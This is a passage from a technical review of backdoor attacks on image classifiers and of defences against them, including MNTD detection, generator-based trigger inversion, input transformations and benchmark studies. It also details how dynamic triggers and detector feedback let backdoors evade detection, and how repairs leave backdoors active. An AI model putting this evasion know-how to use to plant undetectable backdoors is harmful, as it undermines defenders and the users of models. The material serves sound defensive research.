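*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019) presents MNTD, a detection method that doesn't assume any particular attack strategy. The defender trains many models, some clean and some with backdoors from a wide range of simulated attacks. A meta-classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on a set of query inputs, which the defender optimises at the same time. MNTD still depends on new backdoors affecting those outputs in a similar way to the simulated ones.

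Salem and colleagues trained 50 meta-classifiers on CIFAR-10 models. A higher score means a model is more likely to have a backdoor. The average score was 67.1 for static backdoors, but 3.1 for Random Backdoor, 0.5 for BaN and 1.5 for c-BaN, the three dynamic attacks. They state in their abstract that the dynamic attacks bypass MNTD.

Their detection rates don't support that. At the default threshold, 98% of the meta-classifiers flagged the Random Backdoor model, 74% flagged the BaN model, and 98% flagged the c-BaN model. Feedback might explain the lower rate for BaN, but c-BaN also used feedback and did no better than random patches. The results also omit the false-alarm rate for clean models, so even a 98% detection rate is hard to interpret.

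When Salem and colleagues used a detector of this kind as an extra source of feedback, detection of c-BaN fell from 98% to 2%. Feedback helped the attacker here, although it came from the detector as well as the target model.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* also covers attackers who know the defence. In a more robust version of MNTD, the defender chooses part of the detector at random when using it, so the attacker can't prepare for that part. This version reached an AUC of about 90% against such attackers. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%.

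### A trigger generator for the defender

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a single 3-by-3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and ran trigger inversion from different random starting points. The recovered triggers differed widely and formed a continuous set, and many worked better than the original. Removing one could leave the rest in place, so the team trained a generator to cover the whole set.

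An ordinary GAN would need examples of triggers, which the defender doesn't have. Feedback from the backdoored model takes their place. For a generator $G$ that turns random noise $z$ into a patch, the loss is

$$L = \max\big(0,\ \beta - F(G(z))\big) - \alpha\, \hat{I}$$

$F$ is the probability that the model assigns to the target label when the patch is on a clean image. The first term falls to zero once this probability reaches $\beta$. $\hat{I}$ estimates the variety of the generated patches. Without a reward for variety, the generator produces only a few patterns, much as BaN did on MNIST. This defence is close to BaN with the victim frozen and that reward added.

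To repair the model, the defender puts generated patches on a small share of clean images, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the model on them. Qiao and colleagues tested 51 black-and-white patterns, which cover all 512 possible ones if rotations, reflections and colour inversions count as the same pattern. Before the repair, the original triggers had an attack success rate above 92%. Fine-tuning with the original trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have, reduced the rate to 2.4% on average. The best generator setting reduced it to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case. Fine-tuning with a single recovered trigger left it between 2.4% and 51.4%.

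One backdoored model responded to a checkerboard, its inverse, and some patterns in between, so a single recovered trigger can't represent them all. But the method requires the defender to know the trigger's approximate size, and the experiments used 8,000 clean images. The generator also produces small patches that don't depend on the input image, so it couldn't reproduce a trigger like LIRA's.

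Later work has extended trigger inversion beyond patches. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues argue that earlier methods search for a static pixel pattern and miss triggers that act on a model's internal features. They therefore constrain the search in feature space.

In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues suggest that inversion works because backdoored models often tolerate a lot of noise on the trigger, so a gradient search only has to come close to it. In their tests of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, including LIRA, Neural Cleanse generally did better against triggers that tolerated more noise, and this tolerance accounted for 60% of the variation in detection. They also note that inversion methods won nine of the 11 rounds of TrojAI, a competition in detecting backdoored models. But they also showed that a backdoor can work without this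 tolerance, so defenders can't count on it.

### Resizing, cropping and denoising

A defender can also alter every incoming image to try to damage the trigger. Salem and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 against a Random Backdoor model with one target label and a c-BaN model with ten.

| Change to the image | ASR, Random Backdoor | Loss of clean accuracy | ASR, c-BaN | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
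| Flip | 93.4% | Not significant | 88.6% | Not significant |
| Add a border and crop at random | 89.2% | 0.25 points | 73.2% | 0.7 points |
| Shrink to half width and height, then enlarge | 57.4% | 15.4 points | 66.5% | 15.9 points |

Only shrinking brought both rates below 70%, and it reduced accuracy too much for most uses. Including these changes in the victim's training made little difference. It is hard to tell whether c-BaN's patches are more or less robust than random ones because the numbers of target labels differ.

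An autoencoder trained on clean images did better on simple pictures. It reconstructs each input and tends to lose unfamiliar details, such as a trigger. On MNIST, this stopped c-BaN and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate by only 25 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.8 points.

Faint, fine-grained triggers may be easier to damage than these visible patches, as the effect of blurring on Checkerboard suggests.

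### Independent tests of defences

In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. Most of the papers tested old attacks with visible triggers, especially BadNets and Blended, and the review found only one case with a dynamically generated trigger. For about 58% of the defences, researchers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences and five attacks. The attacks included Narcissus, which relies on feedback from a surrogate, but not Input-Aware, LIRA or COMBAT. On CIFAR-100, the best defences reduced the ASR of simple patches and overlays to 1% or less, with clean accuracy between 60% and 70%. Against Narcissus, the most usable result was an ASR of about 22% with clean accuracy of about 53%. Defences that lowered the ASR further also reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Narcissus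 also keeps its labels correct, so the gap can't be attributed to the surrogate's feedback alone.

Results also depended on the size of the task. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet set, only one defence, Metasift, brought the average ASR down to 1% or less while keeping clean accuracy between about 66% and 80%. The others either left the backdoor active or ruined the model's accuracy. More than 73% of the defences in the review had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, where several of them got much better results.

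*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* independently tests the input-aware attack against two methods of repairing a model. BAN, published in 2024, fine-tunes the model on clean images while disturbing its neurons with adversarial noise. In this test, it used clean images equal to 5% of the training set. The older method, NAD, fine-tunes the model to imitate the internal attention patterns of a clean one. The table shows the ASR for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poison rate of 10% in the first column.

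| Trigger | No defence | After BAN | After NAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.3% | 11.7% | 8.9% |
| Blended | 84.0% | 9.4% | 7.9% |
| WaNet | 60.3% | 8.6% | 10.4% |
| Input-aware | 88.3% | 21.1% | 10.4% |

These triggers scored about 10% on clean models, so NAD removed their effect almost entirely. But NAD relied on a clean model trained on the whole unpoisoned dataset, and a defender who had such a model could use it instead. BAN's assumption is more realistic, and the input-aware trigger survived BAN best.

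The input-aware attack had a lower attack success rate in the independent test than in Nguyen and Tran's own experiments (88.3% against 99.3%), and the backdoored model had a lower clean accuracy (78.9% against 94.7%). The difference probably comes more from the training than from the trigger, because the unpoisoned model in the independent test also had a clean accuracy of only 79.0%.

The new version of the attack may also differ from the original. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes a generator trained jointly with the classifier but does not mention the cross-trigger mode, without which the triggers would be easier to remove. The triggers were also conspicuous. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the triggered CIFAR-10 images scored 0.01 against the unmodified images, compared with 0.94 for the BadNets patch.

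The paper also tested a defender who has already recovered the trigger and fine-tunes the model on triggered images with their correct labels. This fine-tuning brought the ASR of the original trigger close to chance for the other attacks but didn't fully remove the input-aware backdoor. The paper suggests this is because the trigger varies between images.

### Triggers the attacker did not choose

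A low attack success rate for the original trigger doesn't prove that a repair worked, because other patterns may still activate the backdoor. *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) showed that someone with access to a poisoned model can find such patterns without the original trigger or the training data.

One method first makes the model less sensitive to small changes. It adds noise to many copies of an image, denoises each copy, and takes the model's most common classification. Adversarial examples against this smoothed model often contained coloured spots related to the hidden trigger. A person then chose a spot and made a patch from it, either by copying its colour or by cropping the spot from the image. On ImageNet and TrojAI models, some of these patches worked at least as well as the original trigger.

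Sun and colleagues also report that their procedure didn't break clean classifiers, so the new patches seem to depend on the backdoor and not on a weakness that all classifiers share. They tested only patch triggers, and they acknowledge that their own experience may have helped them choose good spots. In a user study, the method also helped other people recognise poisoned classifiers.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* looks for the backdoor in the model's features. If $\mu_{\text{trig}}$ and $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ are the average features of images with and without the trigger, the backdoor direction is

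$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}}{\|\mu_{\text{trig}} - \mu_{\text{clean}}\|_2}$$

In one test, the researchers moved the features of 100 clean images along $d$ without changing any pixels. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger would have moved them. It reached almost 100% at the full distance.

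They then computed, for each image, a perturbation that led to the target label and moved the features along $d$. These alternative triggers succeeded on 74% to 87% of images after BAN and 63% to 85% after NAD. For the input-aware model, they succeeded on 74.2% after BAN and 85.0% after NAD, although the original trigger had dropped to 21.1% and 10.4%. The paper concludes that these repairs had suppressed the known trigger but left the backdoor in the model. More hopefully for detection, it also concludes that a defender needs to find only some pattern that activates the backdoor, not the exact trigger.

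The evidence is weaker than for the patches of Sun and colleagues because one control is missing. The researchers tested the original triggers on clean models but don't report how often a newly computed perturbation of the same size makes those models predict the target label. They moved the features along $d$ to try to rule out ordinary adversarial examples, but they also found that $d$ mainly raises the target label's score, so an adversarial example for that label may move the features in much the same direction.

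The input-aware model was also harder to attack by ordinary adversarial means before any repair. On CIFAR-10, an adversarial attack aimed at the target label, with changes of up to 8 out of 255, succeeded on 97% to 99% of images for the models with BadNets, Blended and WaNet backdoors, but on only 22% for the input-aware model. The paper suggests that this is because the input-aware model's triggers are specific to each image. Joint training with the generator may also have made the model more resistant to small perturbations. Testing a clean model trained in the same way could help settle this.
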